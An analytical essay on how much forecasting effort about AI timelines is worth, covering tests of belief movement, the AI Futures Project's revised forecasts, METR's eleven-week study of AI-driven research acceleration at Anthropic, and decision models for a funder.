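Nearly all the questions were also about events that outsiders could check. They didn't cover what raters would learn from a company's private records, which could be far more informative about automated research.

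A funder deciding whether to pay for a study should ask forecasters about its possible results, not whether somebody will publish it. If forecasters give Anthropic only a 10% chance of releasing its figures on computing power, an indicator based on publication will score badly even if the figures would be very revealing. Before March, the funder could ask a dozen forecasters with different views how likely they would think a Superhuman AI Researcher is before 2031, given each plausible result of each affordable study. If hardly anyone's answer would cross 38%, the funder has a good reason not to fund those studies, though somebody may later think of a better one.

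## Testing a split against how forecasts have moved

Forecasters can misjudge how much a study would change their minds, but we can check their estimates against their past revisions. If people learn from evidence, their uncertainty should fall on average by as much as their forecasts move, when both are measured on a suitable scale.

### Movement and lost uncertainty

Augenblick and Rabin (2021), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating*, turned this idea into a statistical test. For a yes-or-no question, they measure uncertainty as p(1 − p), where p is the forecaster's probability. This is 0.25 when p is 50% and zero when the forecaster is certain. They measure movement by squaring each change in p and adding the squares. If someone updates by Bayes' rule, their expected movement equals the expected fall in p(1 − p).

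In one of their examples, a person forecasts the chance that two tosses of a fair coin will both land heads. The forecast starts at 25%, so the uncertainty is 3/16. If the first toss is tails, the forecast drops to 0%, a movement of 1/16. If it is heads, the forecast rises to 50% and then goes to either 0% or 100%, a total movement of 1/16 + 4/16, or 5/16. The average of 1/16 and 5/16 is 3/16, which equals the uncertainty that the two tosses removed.

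This is the law of total variance applied to one revision after another. When a forecast changes from p to p′, the movement minus the lost uncertainty is

(2p − 1)(p − p′)

A coherent forecaster's next forecast equals the current one on average, so this excess averages to zero. The excess is positive when a forecast moves back towards 50%, so the test mostly detects people who become confident and then have to retreat. If a forecast starts at exactly 50%, the excess is zero whatever the next forecast is, so a revision from 50% is never evidence against the forecaster.

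A forecaster who has stated a split can check it in the same way. Suppose someone at 60% says the coming quarter's evidence will remove 10% of their variance of 0.24. Their squared revision should average 0.024, which means a typical change of about 15 percentage points. If their quarterly revisions are usually nearer 30 points, they are either learning more than they expected or overreacting. Comparing their squared revisions with the fall in p(1 − p) helps to tell which, because overreaction produces movement without an equal loss of uncertainty.

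### Forecasters who move too much

Augenblick and Rabin applied the test to more than three thousand people who forecast nearly 300 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014. On average, the forecasts moved 20% more than the uncertainty fell. People whose forecasts moved a lot on one event also tended to move a lot on others, so the excess seems to be partly a personal habit. Prices on a large sports betting market came close to passing the test after the researchers removed rapid changes that looked like trading noise.

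Forecasts can move too much because people overreact to news or forget older evidence when new evidence arrives. They can move too little because people underreact or cling to their first impression. The same person may make both errors. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) found that people made too much of weak evidence and too little of strong evidence, both in an experiment and in betting and financial markets. Someone forecasting AI timelines might therefore update too much after each new benchmark score and too little after a long investigation inside a company.

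If AI forecasters show the same 20% excess movement as geopolitical forecasters, about a sixth of their movement involves no real learning. A funder who judged past studies by how far they moved people's forecasts would then overvalue those studies.

### How little one history can prove

Suppose a forecaster's probability that a milestone arrives before 2031 goes from 30% to 45%, then 40%, then 65%. The movement is 0.0225 + 0.0025 + 0.0625 = 0.0875, while the uncertainty has risen slightly, from 0.21 to 0.2275. If the milestone then arrives before 2031, the last step from 65% to 100% adds 0.1225 and brings total movement to 0.21, exactly the uncertainty at the start. Before that last step, the forecaster looks like somebody who keeps changing their mind and learns nothing.

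A single series of forecasts has to move a lot before we can conclude that the forecaster is updating incorrectly. Augenblick and Rabin show that a forecaster who starts at 50% and updates correctly has less than a 5% chance of producing movement above 2.07. Their simulations suggest that the real cutoff is nearer 1.31. Reaching even 1.31 takes 33 revisions of 20 points each, or more than eight years of quarterly updates. They also found that nobody can reject a single series for moving too little, because the decisive evidence may not have come yet.

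Testing many questions together works much better, but it needs enough total movement in the forecasts, at least 3 by their rule of thumb. It also needs questions that don't all depend on the same events, and AI timeline questions mostly do.

Medians are no substitute for probabilities, partly because the significance of a shift depends on how wide a range of outcomes the forecaster considers possible. Augenblick and Rabin imagine an estimate that swings between 0.01 and 0.99 many times. This almost never happens to a sensible forecaster if the outcome must be 0 or 1, but such swings might be routine if it could be anything from −1,000 to 1,000. Likewise, a two-year shift in a median is a large revision for a forecaster who is sure to within three years and a small one for someone whose range covers four decades.

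Medians can also drift predictably. Someone who gives a milestone a 20% chance of arriving each year has a median in the fourth year. If the first year passes without it, which is 80% likely, the median moves to the fifth. The forecaster can expect this delay without having made a mistake. The mean doesn't drift predictably, because the small chance of an early arrival balances the likely delay.

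### The AI Futures Project's revisions

The AI Futures Project has revised its forecasts often enough to be a tempting case for the test. Its December 2025 model gave much later dates than its *AI 2027* scenario had that April. The group moved its dates earlier in April 2026, partly because time horizons were doubling faster and partly because coding agents had suddenly become popular. In August, Lifland and colleagues reported only slightly earlier dates but somewhat more confidence.

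| Forecast made | Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder | Lifland's median | Gap between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of 2026 | Late 2029 | Early 2032 | Just over two years |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 | Two years |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 | 26 months |

Over eight months, both men moved their forecasts about two years earlier, but the gap between the forecasts hardly changed. They learned from the evidence that progress was fast, but it didn't resolve whatever they disagreed about.

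On 10 November, Lifland and colleagues wrote that they all now thought a Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive in 2027, if nobody deliberately slows progress substantially. In August, even Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, had given only a 50% chance that it would arrive before 2029. In November, the group also gave a 35–65% chance that Top-Expert-Dominating AI, the later milestone at which AI could do nearly all office work, would arrive before 2028.

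Several simpler methods supported the new dates. Extending the recent trend in AI's research taste gave July or September 2027. Extending the levels of automation Anthropic reported gave late 2027, and extending its employees' estimates of how much AI speeds them up gave mid-2028. The group's full model gave February 2027 after they discarded every run that didn't match the measured acceleration. These methods all rely heavily on data from one company, so their agreement is less reassuring than it looks.

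Kokotajlo's 50% is the clearest published probability to start from, but it is also the one value from which the test can't fail. If he now gives 80%, the movement is 0.09, and the uncertainty has also fallen by 0.09, from 0.25 to 0.16. That would mean that 36% of his variance had gone in under three months. If he had said in August that he expected to lose 10%, a jump this large wouldn't by itself show that he had underestimated how much he could learn, because a 28% chance of a 30-point jump, up or down, with no change otherwise, also gives an expected loss of 10%.

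Lifland's August percentiles allow a rough version of the test for a different question. A straight line between them gives about a 20% chance of an Automated Coder before 2028. He now thinks a Superhuman AI Researcher is likely in 2027, and an Automated Coder normally comes earlier, so his probability for the Automated Coder must have risen above 50%. If it is now 60%, the movement is 0.16, while the uncertainty has risen from 0.16 to 0.24. The movement clearly exceeds the reduction in uncertainty, but this is only weak evidence of incoherence, because a coherent forecaster at 20% has up to a one-in-three chance of reaching 60% at some point.

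His uncertainty about 2028 rose even though his range of dates almost certainly narrowed. In August he put half his probability on an Automated Coder arriving after January 2030, including 10% after October 2070, and much of that probability must have moved into the next year or so. Until August the three forecasters' dates had mostly moved without converging. In November they moved and converged, with all three medians for the Superhuman AI Researcher now in the same year.

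The round trip since 2025 is a little suspicious. If a forecaster had gone from 45% to 20% on some question about 2027 and then back to 45%, the trip would have added 0.125 of movement, about half the original uncertainty, without removing any uncertainty. The group attributed most of the December change to better modelling rather than new evidence, so that change may reflect instability in the equations more than overreaction to news. A proper calculation could use the probabilities for a fixed question from the dated forecasts on the group's website, but it would still rest on a handful of revisions by three colleagues who talk to each other.

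### A scenario that was behind and then ahead

The group can also check itself by grading the scenario's predictions. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that the quantities they had predicted were moving at about 65% of the scenario's pace. OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead, at about $20 billion a year against a predicted $18 billion. Scores on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems, were well behind, with the best at 74.5% by mid-2025, when the scenario predicted 85%.

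At a steady 65% of the scenario's pace, takeoff would run from late 2027 to mid-2029 instead of taking place within 2027. But the 65% came from grouping predictions into categories before averaging. Averaging the individual predictions gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The choice of method therefore affected the estimate as much as the next five months of data, which raised it from 65% to about 75%. By August the group's range was 70–90%.

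In February they judged that the speed-up in AI research was behind the scenario's schedule. In November they calculated that it was five months ahead. AI probably didn't change that much relative to the scenario in nine months. More likely, outsiders had very poor measurements of the speed-up, and then METR got to look inside a company.

### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, and METR published its assessment on 5 November. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the staffing at the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people. The METR staff interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. They took no payment, but Anthropic gave them free use of its models, mostly for analysing the data. Lorica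 (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that they did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or unreleased models.

The main published measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR found that scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the scores gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9.

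Including other developers' models lowered the figure to 1.4. METR thought this might be because Anthropic's older scores were too low, which would exaggerate its acceleration, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are. Overall, METR judged that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, though neither 1.3 nor 3 times would have surprised it. Some of its staff disagreed, according to *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026).

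METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the current acceleration. It guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration, but thought other factors had probably contributed to its first part, in late 2025. AI could not yet contribute very significantly to the most important parts of training without human help, but Anthropic's researchers told METR of "signs of life" suggesting this might change soon.

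Anthropic had the right to remove anything that wasn't already public. METR reports that the company said it redacted most of the key evidence because it could speed up other AI developers. The redacted material includes estimates of algorithmic progress, important intermediate measurements, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Cotra, who didn't see the full version, notes that the reasons for attributing the continuing acceleration to AI are also missing.

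Readers therefore have to trust METR more than METR would like. It disclosed that one member of the team had discussed a job with Anthropic, received an offer and turned it down, and that a colleague without this conflict had reviewed the person's work. It also acknowledged that it might lose access in future if it criticised redactions. Midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided computing power between capabilities and safety. Readers should probably give the estimate less weight than they would if its evidence were attached, though none of this suggests that the estimate is wrong.

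### What Anthropic already knew in August

Anthropic's public risk report in August said that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less definite. Its central estimate was just under two, which the company thought was more likely too high than too low, though it also considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

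A second METR document, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low. But METR thinks those models may already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

Also in August, the AI Futures Project published forecasts in which a large acceleration by November was very unlikely. Somebody at Anthropic could have corrected them in an afternoon. A forecaster with the company's data could have reduced the uncertainty much more than one with only public benchmarks. Mowshowitz observes that the released models alone could support the view that progress jumped once, when Anthropic's Mythos model arrived, and otherwise continued at the same rate. That view becomes untenable when the internal models are included.

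Arguably, the outsiders should have known anyway. Six weeks before METR's report, the document accompanying Claude Opus 5.5 had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times, and Mowshowitz argues that people at the companies had been saying for months that their private information pointed to short timelines. Some of November's movement may therefore have come from people using evidence they already had. That part of the uncertainty was also reducible, through reading and thinking rather than a new study.

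Inside access didn't remove the uncertainty. Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, and METR replaced estimates like his with a range of 1.3 to 3. Anyone who moved from the narrow range to METR's is now less certain about the present pace of research, but probably closer to the truth.

### A result with a chance of under 4%

Even in Kokotajlo's version of the August model, the 1.7-fold acceleration that Lifland and colleagues inferred from METR's figures had less than a 4% chance. Applying METR's 80% on a logarithmic scale gives a number close to 1.7, since 2^0.8 is about 1.74.

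This output is central to the model, so a surprise there is good evidence against it, even though any model with dozens of outputs will eventually get one badly wrong. Suppose that in August a forecaster was 90% confident that the model was sound. An acceleration this large had a 4% chance if the model was sound, and the forecaster thought it had a 30% chance if it wasn't. The total chance of the result was then 0.9 × 0.04 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.066, or 6.6%. After seeing it, the forecaster should raise the chance that the model is unsound from 10% to 0.03/0.066, or 45%.

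The calculation assumes the 1.7 is accurate. If AI accounted for half of the acceleration instead of 80%, the same method would give 1.4. If overall progress was only 1.3 times as fast as before, the AI-driven part would be about 1.2. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that could rule out these lower figures, so outsiders can't easily tell how wrong the model was.

The model's stated uncertainty was probably too narrow, since many of its inputs were guesses and its runs allowed little for mistakes in the equations. But a distribution of the right width in the wrong place would also have missed. One observation can't distinguish these two errors, which would need different repairs. Widening the ranges would also give more probability to very slow progress, which the November evidence doesn't support.

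A forecaster who had used the August runs to estimate the value of inside access would have put it far too low. In those runs, METR would almost never have found an acceleration this large, so the study would rarely have moved anyone's dates by a year or more. Any split that a forecaster calculates from their own model has this weakness, because the calculation leaves out what a study could reveal about possibilities missing from the model.

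### When nearly everyone errs in the same direction

Other groups besides the AI Futures Project also underestimated AI progress. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared 18 months of forecasts with what had happened by October. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic.

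| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics, at the end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, at the end of 2026 | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| 80% time horizon at the end of 2026 | 3 hours (most forecasters) | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at the end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
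| Share of work tasks done with AI at the end of 2025 | 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% |

Todd was more bullish than most forecasters on both tests. The largest errors were in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of more than a thousand AI researchers, the median forecast was that AI would solve an open problem on the scale of the Millennium Prize problems in about 2054. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026. He had given this a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027.

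These five misses all went in the same direction, but they weren't independent, so they are weaker evidence of ignorance or bias than they would otherwise be. Todd explains that in early 2025 nobody knew whether AI would stay on the faster trend that had begun in 2024 or return to the older, slower one, and he often put his forecast halfway between the two. If the misses had been independent and forecasters were as likely to be too fast as too slow, five in a row in the same direction would happen only one time in sixteen.

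A forecaster who does that will miss in the same direction on nearly every question, whichever trend holds. If progress had slowed, Todd would have written that everyone had overestimated AI. Five questions that depend on the same trend are closer to one observation than to five.

The width of the forecasts is more revealing than the direction of the misses, because someone who thought both trends were possible should have given ranges wide enough to include both. In three of Todd's five formal forecasts, the outcome fell within his range or was on track to. The other two were far too slow. Todd also admits he hadn't realized that, on the curve benchmarks usually follow, going from 2% to 4% is about as big a step as going from 10% to 20%. Better forecasters could have avoided that mistake with the evidence they already had.

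The ranking of the groups also calls for caution. Experts may have beaten superforecasters because they knew more about AI, which would mean some of the superforecasters' uncertainty was reducible. But when progress is fast, people who expect fast progress score better, even if they always expect it. Company leaders would probably have come last if the older trend had returned.

The forecasts also didn't all err in the same direction. Respondents to a separate survey about 2025 expected a score of 88% on SWE-bench Verified by the end of the year, and the best model got 81%. Todd and most other forecasters correctly predicted that AI would not yet have large effects on employment or economic growth. A mistaken guess about one trend fits these results better than a general habit of underestimating AI, because it need not affect other forecasts.

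Todd says he had corrected both mistakes by the end of 2025 and that his forecasts then became more accurate. Forecasts made since then are a better test of bias, because forecasters knew the faster trend had continued. If most of these forecasts still turn out too slow across questions as different as mathematics, revenue and employment, it will be much harder to blame the errors on a single unlucky guess.

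## Deciding how much forecasting effort is worth

Even if most of the uncertainty in a timeline forecast is reducible, a funder may be right to spend nothing on reducing it. Evidence is worth buying only if it arrives before the decision date, could change the choice, and costs less than the gain from choosing better. In an earlier example, a study of long-run limits on chips and energy would have removed seven-eighths of the expected squared error, but it was worth nothing to a funder whose decision depended on the next four years.

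### What the answer would be worth

In 2022 Tristan Cook modelled a single funder who pays for all work on making AGI go well and must decide how quickly to spend the money. Cook compared two timelines, a short one with a median arrival date of 2027 and a medium one with a median of 2039. The inputs were guesses and the model is four years old, but its method still shows how to put a value on a forecast.

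Cook worked out the best spending schedule for each of two timelines, then scored each schedule under both timelines. The score is the probability that AGI goes well, with a discount for later arrival.

| | Short timeline | Medium timeline |
|---|---|---|
| Early-spending plan | 0.213 | 0.127 |
| Patient plan | 0.178 | 0.172 |

Suppose the funder thinks the two timelines are equally likely and has only these two plans. Early spending averages 0.170 and patience averages 0.175, so the funder should be patient. A funder who knew which timeline was true would average 0.1925, which is 0.0175, or 10%, more than patience.

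A real study would sometimes point to the wrong timeline. The funder should switch to early spending only if the short timeline is more than 56% likely, so a study has to be right more than 56% of the time to be worth anything.

| How often the study is right | Average fall in variance | Gain in score |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | 1% | 0 |
| 60% | 4% | 0.0015 |
| 80% | 36% | 0.0095 |
| 100% | 100% | 0.0175 |

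The gains are smaller for most funders, because they can also spend at an intermediate pace. Suppose a blended plan scores 0.200 under the short timeline and 0.160 under the medium one. At even odds it averages 0.180, which is higher than either of the other plans. Perfect information now adds 0.0125 instead of 0.0175, and the study that is right 80% of the time adds 0.0045, less than half as much as before. The study that is right 60% of the time adds nothing, because the funder would choose the blended plan whatever it found.

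To compare a study's gain with its price, the funder needs to know how much a small change in the budget would change the score. If cutting the budget by 1% would lower the score by 0.0005, the 80% study is worth up to 19% of the budget with two plans and up to 9% with three.

Cook's summary doesn't match the scores. It gives a 40% gain for someone who was nearly certain of the medium timeline and switches to the short one, and 20% for the reverse. The scores imply gains of about 20% (from 0.178 to 0.213) and 35% (from 0.127 to 0.172), respectively, which are safer to use because anyone can check the arithmetic. Both gains apply to people who were confident and wrong. Someone at even odds has less to gain, since the patient plan does tolerably well either way.

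Cook also found that changing one's credence in the short timeline by less than ten percentage points gains little or nothing, and that even moving between 40% and 60% hardly matters. We would expect this if a funder can adjust the spending rate smoothly. Close to the best plan, the loss from a small mistake grows roughly with the square of the mistake, so correcting a ten-point error brings about a twenty-fifth of the benefit of correcting a fifty-point one.

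In another version of the model, people choose between building up their capacity and using it up on immediate work. Mistakes can do more harm in this version, where someone who wrongly acts on the short timeline scores 0.148 instead of 0.217. But at even odds, perfect information adds only 0.0105, about 6%, and the study that is right 80% of the time adds 0.0015. A more harmful mistake can make evidence less valuable if it also makes one option the obvious choice. Here, the patient plan is so much safer that a person should abandon it only when at least 77% sure of the short timeline, and few studies could make them that sure.

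### Whether timelines research is overrated

Brundage (2022), in *Why AGI timeline research/discourse might be overrated*, accepted that better timelines were important in absolute terms but thought them less useful than they first appeared. He argued that earlier work had already made the easiest gains by establishing that AGI this century was a serious possibility. He also drew on his own job, where he and his colleagues had been confident that AI would get much better at generating language and images between 2020 and 2022. It did, but knowing this in advance didn't help them prepare that much. When each system appeared, people still had to analyse it, including risks that nobody could have anticipated, and coordinate with other organisations.

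The forecast in that example was accurate, but it gave Brundage and his colleagues few new things to do. He wanted people who were betting their careers on timeline work to have good answers to his objections, but he didn't want everyone to stop doing it.

The leader of PauseAI US, a group that campaigns for an indefinite pause in frontier AI development, goes further and argues that people have known for years that the risk is too high and too close, and that anyone whose plan changes with every new forecast should find a more robust one. She has also watched people abandon projects that would peak around 2029 and spend months looking for faster ones, which usually turned out to be worse.

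People who misuse the median of a forecast can gain more from using the whole forecast than from getting a better one. Suppose a slow project would produce 1 unit of good in 2027, 2 in 2028, and 4 in both 2029 and 2030, while a fast one would produce 1.5 every year. Each year's work counts only if AI hasn't arrived by the end of that year, and the chances of that are 80%, 60%, 45% and 35%. The median arrival date is in 2029, so a person who treats it as a deadline and stops counting at the end of 2028 sees a tie, at 3 units each. Weighting all four years' output by the chance that it counts gives the slow project 5.2 units and the fast one 3.3.

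John Wentworth makes the narrower claim that timelines are mostly irrelevant to strategy in alignment research. An alignment researcher might work on the same problem whether AGI is 30 or 100 years away. Someone discussing his argument suggested that timelines would matter even to a plan as drastic as buying up the chip companies only if AGI were less than about five years away, because new manufacturers would eventually replace the lost supply. This was a reasonable case for ignoring the difference between 30 and 100 years. It is much less convincing now that published forecasts for advanced AI range from next year to the 2050s, since some of them fall within those five years.

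Some people do have to make decisions that depend on AI timelines. A student choosing whether to spend years on a credential needs to know whether it will still be useful, and so does an organisation considering programmes for high-school students. One commenter on Wentworth's argument believed that people working on policy find timelines quite relevant to their decisions, mainly for setting priorities. One defender of timeline models agreed with PauseAI that people plan too much around a single year, but pointed out that many officials who may make important decisions still don't expect powerful AI this decade. A careful forecast gives those officials a reason to pay attention.

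The critics are right about people who would do the same thing at every credible date, probably including many of those who follow timelines most closely. Anyone who can't name a forecast that would change their plans should probably read fewer forecasts. But the criticism doesn't apply to our funder, because the funder should switch from building capacity to fast grants once the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher before 2031 passes 38%.

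### Planning for many dates at once

In *Broad Timelines*, written for Forethought, the philosopher Toby Ord argues that most people should have broad timelines rather than short or long ones. He finds a narrow range hard to justify because well-informed experts disagree and many of them give wide ranges themselves. His own distribution for transformative AI, published earlier in 2026, has a median of 2038 and an 80% interval of 3 to 100 years.

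Ord warns against treating this uncertainty as permission to choose a convenient date. A mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year shouldn't carry on as normal just because the experts also find it credible that nothing will happen. Ord also thinks that waiting for certainty means acting so late that only blunt responses remain.

But Ord doesn't think everyone should therefore rush. He once believed there was too little time left to write another book, since a book takes about five years to have a real effect. He then noticed he gave transformative AI only a one in five chance of arriving within five years, so the book kept 80% of its expected value. He guesses that in about half of cases, people whose best option takes five to ten years to have an effect should stay with it, because it is often several times better than their next best.

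The result depends heavily on the forecast. If there is a one in five chance that AI arrives first, which is Ord's figure, a book has to be 1.25 times as good as an option that pays off immediately. If the chance is 60%, it has to be 2.5 times as good. The AI Futures Project's November forecasts would put many people nearer the second case, so evidence could matter a great deal to an author even though it could not remove the long tail of later dates.

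Lasting disagreement is also weaker evidence for a broad distribution than Ord suggests. Experts may disagree because a company hasn't released the data that would settle their argument. A broad distribution is still right for anyone who can't see those data, but that is no reason to give up on getting them.

A planner has to consider both how likely each date is and how much good they could do if it turned out to be right. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) calls the second of these leverage, and compares it for full automation of AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 and 2045. Longer timelines leave more time to understand the problem and build up resources, which counts against the common assumption that short timelines offer the most leverage because fewer people are working on the problem and the danger is greater. The effective altruism community,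 a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, has grown by roughly 10–25% a year, and eight more years of that growth would multiply its resources by between two and six.

In the note's two sets of estimates, the future is about 30–50% more valuable if automation comes in 2035 rather than 2027, assuming that AI doesn't take over. Focusing on 2027 is therefore better only if a person could reduce the risk of takeover by 30–50% more in that scenario than in the 2035 one, before allowing for which date is likelier. Forethought thinks this may well be true of experienced researchers who can start today. It suggests that funders focus on dates closer to 2035, because large sums are hard to spend well in a year. For work on improving the future in other ways, it tentatively favours even later dates.

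The estimates are fragile, and Forethought admits that it could have reached the opposite ranking on a different day. They still affect how much evidence is worth. If the funder decided that mistakes mattered 1.5 times as much in futures where AI arrives late, the 5 units lost by making fast grants too early would become 7.5, and the threshold would rise from 38% to 48%. A study that could move the forecast from 35% to 45% would then be worthless, because the forecast would no longer cross the threshold.

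### The dispute over forecasting grants

*Forecasting is way overrated and we should stop funding it* is a 2026 post by a forecaster once ranked first on the forecasting site Manifold. It estimates that effective altruist donors have spent close to $100 million on forecasting, including tens of millions on the Forecasting Research Institute, and that people have put thousands of person-years into it. The author credits other grants with getting hens out of cages and saving lives from malaria, but can't find comparable results from forecasting. The post argues that donors who make risky bets in the hope of a few big wins also have to stop when the wins don't come.

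The author's explanation is that forecasting is fun. It lets people compete, bet on their beliefs and feel that they are improving the world's knowledge when they move a prediction market from 57% to 53%. The author also argues that if forecasts were valuable, buyers would be paying teams to answer important questions, and most of the money wouldn't have gone to platforms and tools.

The Forecasting Research Institute's chief executive, who declared his conflict of interest, shared several of these worries. He wrote that the institute's work had informed AI companies' safety policies and advised senior US national security officials, though he could give few details. In one partly public example, forecasters in an earlier tournament had expected AI to reach the top of most existing benchmarks within a few years, but had indicated that progress on those benchmarks wouldn't settle their disagreements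 about AI's effects. The grantmaker Coefficient Giving told the institute that these results had helped inspire a call for better benchmarks.

He also volunteered that typical experts and superforecasters had often underestimated AI progress, and that the institute hadn't yet identified which forecasters people should trust. He thought the fair comparison was with think tanks and organisations that publish data, whose benefits are also spread thinly and hard to measure.

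The critic replied that the value of the institute's work was hard to measure but not impossible. The institute could estimate how much each changed decision was worth and how much its work had raised the chance of that change. To use made-up numbers, if forecasts raised the chance that a grantmaker would choose a better design for a $25 million programme by 10 percentage points, and the better design would achieve 20% more, the forecasts were worth about $500,000. Other commenters doubted that the institute's influence had been good, since influencing a company's safety policy only helps if the advice is right.

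Asking for such estimates is fair, and outsiders can't check the institute's best evidence because it is confidential. But the total already spent doesn't help much in judging whether the next study is worth funding. A funder with a decision due in March isn't buying a platform or a tournament, so the most useful advice in the post for that funder is to start with a problem and then look for a tool. The decision-theoretic approach also requires this.

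### Seven ways to spend the effort

| Kind of effort | What it could add | Ready by 1 March 2027? |
|---|---|---|
| Modelling public data | Better use of existing evidence | Yes |
| New measurements | Fresh data on uplift or real work | Small studies only |
| Inside access | A company's private records | Barely, if a company agrees |
| Disclosure | The same records for everybody | Voluntary releases only |
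| Expert panels | What forecasters would conclude from each result | Yes |
| AI forecasters | Large numbers of cheap forecasts | Yes |
| Waiting | Whatever others publish anyway | Under three months' worth |

Modelling takes little effort because the data already exist. METR's Thomas Kwa produced a version of the AI Futures Project's model with only eight parameters. Modellers can also change their forecasts substantially in a short time, as the AI Futures Project did in early 2026. But another model built on the same public data would have the same blind spots. The funder would probably gain more from spending a few days comparing existing models than from commissioning a new one.

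New measurements can cost money and still fail to give reliable results. In February, METR (2026) warned that its latest experiment on AI and programmers' productivity gave an unreliable signal. It had lost developers who refused to work without AI, and it believed that cutting the pay from $150 to $50 an hour had also affected who volunteered. Some participants ran several AI agents at once, so nobody could reliably tell how long they had spent on each task.

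In a study with 2,000 hours of paid work, the lower rate would save $200,000, but it might ruin the result. A funder should first ask whether the right people will agree to take part, and pay for a small pilot if nobody knows.

Researchers can also estimate uplift from existing records. Amy Deng of METR, for example, examined 5,305 transcripts of her colleagues' work with the coding agent Claude Code. This is much quicker than a trial, but the transcripts don't show how long the same work would have taken without AI. As Kinniment and colleagues report, the abilities that matter for AI research are getting harder to measure, so the same money will probably buy less information each year.

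Disclosure could make public the sort of evidence that METR had to go inside a company to see. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes three public measures: how much of the company's AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee its AI agents, and how it divides its computing power. Anthropic gives its own current figures and plans to embed outside evaluators from several organisations, with access comparable to that of its internal risk teams.

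Forecasters already use this kind of data. In November, for example, the AI Futures Project extrapolated Anthropic's automation levels. A snapshot of how the company divides its computing power is less helpful, because Cotra and Tadepalli disagree about how fast computing power for experiments has grown, which a single snapshot can't show. Some of the most useful facts would be easy to publish. Brinsa highlights the date when most of a company's employees got access to a new model, which lets forecasters place unreleased models on the same timeline as released ones.

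A company that chooses its own measures can also drop them when the results become embarrassing. Rules requiring every leading company to report the same figures each quarter would be more valuable than any single study, but legislators won't pass them in time for the first figures to be collected by March. A funder who expects to make similar decisions for years might still pay people to campaign for such rules.

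Expert panels, like the conditional trees, help identify which facts about AI would matter, but they don't produce new facts. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) describes a pilot in which 8 experts and 10 superforecasters predicted the effects of AI research automation given several hypothetical evaluation results. Before buying a study, a funder could similarly ask a panel for predictions given the study's possible results. Twelve people spending 20 minutes on each of 40 questions would take 160 hours and cost $16,000 at $100 an hour.

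AI forecasters might do the same job for about $160. The Forecasting Research Institute's chief executive expects AI to make good forecasts more than a hundred times cheaper and faster. In 2026, results from the institute's benchmark, ForecastBench, suggested that AI could match the best human forecasters in roughly a year if trends continued. AI systems could answer a conditional question for each of the 1,024 combinations of ten yes-or-no indicators, which would be too tedious for a human panel. They can also read confidential documents that a funder wouldn't send to a dozen outside forecasters.

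AI systems' record on ordinary forecasting questions may be a poor guide to how well they forecast AI timelines. Benchmarks score them on questions that resolve within months, and no Superhuman AI Researcher has arrived yet to test them on. Systems that learned from human forecasts may also have learned to underestimate AI progress. For now, the funder could use them to draft questions and look for contradictions, and keep a few people to judge the answers.

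The value of a study depends partly on what is lost by waiting for it. Waiting does the most harm if the timeline is short, which is what the study might reveal. Suppose Cook's funder could have the study that is right 80% of the time by waiting a year, but the delay would reduce the early-spending plan's score by a tenth if the short timeline is true. With the original two plans, the gain from the study would fall from 0.0095 to about 0.001.

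### Half a person-year inside Anthropic

METR's study of Anthropic shows roughly what good evidence can cost. According to Bot Mutiny, about two and a half full-time people worked on it for eleven weeks, or roughly half a person-year. If a person-year costs $400,000 including overheads, the labour cost about $215,000. Lifland and colleagues say the resulting report was the largest single influence on their November forecasts. The study looks like very good value compared with the thousands of person-years in the funding dispute, although most of those went into questions unrelated to AI.

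Whether METR's study would have been good value for a funder depends on the funder's initial forecast. Suppose a funder gave a Superhuman AI Researcher a 30% chance of arriving before 2031, and expected a study like METR's to raise this to 70% with probability one in four and otherwise lower it to about 17%. Before the study, building capacity is the better choice, with an expected loss of 2.4 units. If the study raises the probability to 70%, switching to fast grants cuts the expected loss from 5.6 to 1.5 units. There is a one in four chance of this 4.1-unit reduction, so the study is worth about 1 unit.

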